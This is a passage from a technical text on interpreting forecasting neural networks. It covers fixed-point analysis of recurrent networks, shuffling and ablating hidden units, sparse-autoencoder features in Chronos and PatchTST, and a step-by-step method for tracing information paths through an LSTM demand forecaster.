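The unit that keeps 0.8 of its state has a fixed point at $h = x$ and an eigenvalue of 0.8, so a disturbance halves in about three steps and never quite vanishes. In the delay line, every unit also equals $x$ at the fixed point, but all 16 eigenvalues are 0, so any disturbance is gone after 16 steps. The analysis therefore distinguishes two recurrent networks that permutation cannot.

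Sussillo and Barak worked out the mechanisms of three trained networks in this way. One stored three on-off values, one generated sine waves at a frequency set by its input, and one computed the average of the last two inputs. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), later work found that networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Fixed points are therefore a better basis for comparing networks than individual weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses this method. It searches from six starting states for each rhythm, with the input set to zero, and accepts a point only if the squared distance between $F(h)$ and $h$ is below $10^{-10}$.

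These tasks suit the method better than forecasting does. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* points out that each constant input gives the network a separate set of fixed points. The inputs in its tasks stay constant for whole periods, but a demand forecaster receives a new hour, temperature and set of lags at every step. The forecaster's fixed points therefore change before its state can reach them, and a 16-step window may end long before the state would settle. An analyst could hold the inputs at typical night-time or rush-hour values, but the result would describe conditions that never last long in the network's actual inputs.

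### Disabling hidden units

An analyst can shuffle a hidden unit as well as an input, by replacing the unit's value at a chosen step with its value from another window and running the rest of the network as before. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the forecast errors are unrelated to them, shuffling the single recurrent unit at the last step raises the squared error by 0.22. Shuffling all 16 units in the delay line together raises it by the same amount, but the reliance is spread over many units. The one holding the latest value scores 0.08 and the next 0.051.

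Hidden units that carry the same information cause the same difficulties as neighbouring lags. As Lees and colleagues note, this duplication is likely in networks trained with dropout, because they have to work with some units missing.

In pretrained forecasters, one unit often takes part in several patterns, so recent studies first separate the activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied this method to Chronos-T5-Large, a transformer with 710 million parameters. At each of six places in the model, the autoencoder rewrote 1,024 numbers using 64 of 8,192 features. Mishra then set individual features to zero and measured the rise in CRPS, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts.

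All 392 removals made the forecasts worse. The most damaging one was of a feature in the middle of the encoder, which processes the history. It raised the error by 38.6, compared with a median of 1.3 for the middle. Many features in the middle became active when a simulated series jumped to a new level, while features that responded to seasons were much more common at the end of the encoder. Removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.6 to 25.3 in the middle but lowered it from 3.6 to 2.7 at the end.

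The largest run casts doubt on Mishra's conclusion that every tested feature matters to the forecasts. At the end of the encoder, each of 200 single removals raised the error by nearly the same amount, about 2.37, but removing all 200 together left it practically unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. The increases from single removals probably include the error added by rewriting the activity with the autoencoder. Subtracting the error of the model with rewritten activity but no features removed would isolate the effect of each feature. The study also covers only one family of datasets, and 83% of the features have no label.

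Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found that single features had little effect in PatchTST, a transformer much smaller than Chronos and trained separately for each task. Making the ten most active features five times stronger moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Rewriting the activity with eight times as many features changed the forecast error by 0.2% on average. This suggests that standard benchmarks do not require a network to pack many features into few units. These results do not contradict the large effects in Chronos, because the models differ greatly and the most active features are not necessarily the most important.

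Yıldırım also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in untrained networks, so a plausible label for a feature is weak evidence unless the feature's effect on the forecasts has been measured. These tools are still developing. *TSAE* (2026) proposes a structured version for forecasting models, and *Chronos-2* (2026) leaves to future work the problem of extracting links between series from a pretrained model's internal representations.

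Methods that use internal activity can also build their conclusions into a formula. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) measures how far a pretrained model's internal representation moves each time the window advances by one step, and converts these movements into weights for past values. On weather data, this took 15 seconds, compared with 133 for TimeSHAP, a Shapley-based method. The forecasts passed the paper's test of whether the top-ranked lags matter at 96% of horizons, compared with 65% for TimeSHAP. But each lag's score is a running total of non-negative terms, so as printed it can only stay level or rise with the lag's age, whatever the network does. The paper nevertheless shows weights concentrated on recent lags. Whether the weights rise or fall with age, the formula largely determines the pattern.

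### Using permutation to choose which paths to trace

Permutation can narrow the search inside a network. Petneházi's LSTM has 32 hidden units and 16 time steps, so there are 512 places to intervene in each window. Pairing each place with each of the 23 inputs gives 11,776 combinations. Starting from one group of inputs with a high joint score reduces this to 512.

1. Choose a group with a high joint score at the horizon of interest, and find the windows in which shuffling it raises the error most.
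2. In one of these windows, replace the group's run with one from a window that ends at the same hour of the week.
3. Run the network on both versions and compare the hidden and cell states after every step.
4. Run the altered version again, but copy one entry of the original state into it at one step. Measure how much of the original forecast returns.
5. Repeat step 4 for other entries and steps, and then for sets of entries, since several may share the information.

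Raising the value at step 10 by 1 changes the forecasts of both simple networks by 0.05, but the increase travels through them differently, which the scores don't show. In the single recurrent unit, the state rises by 0.2, and this increase shrinks at every step, to 0.05 at step 16. In the delay line, the full increase of 1 moves from unit to unit and shrinks only in the final weighted sum.

When an entry restores much of the forecast, the analyst can use integrated gradients to find the inputs that set its value, as Kratzert and colleagues did for snow. Repeating the procedure in other windows is important because an LSTM's gates depend on the inputs, so a path that carries the morning's demand on a working day may be closed on a Sunday.

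If a network receives copies of the same input and their effects cancel, permuting one copy alone can produce a high score and lead the analyst to study a path that has no effect on ordinary forecasts. A rarely active input, such as a holiday flag, can score too low for the analyst to choose it for study. Permuting the copies together and scoring rare days separately reduce these risks.
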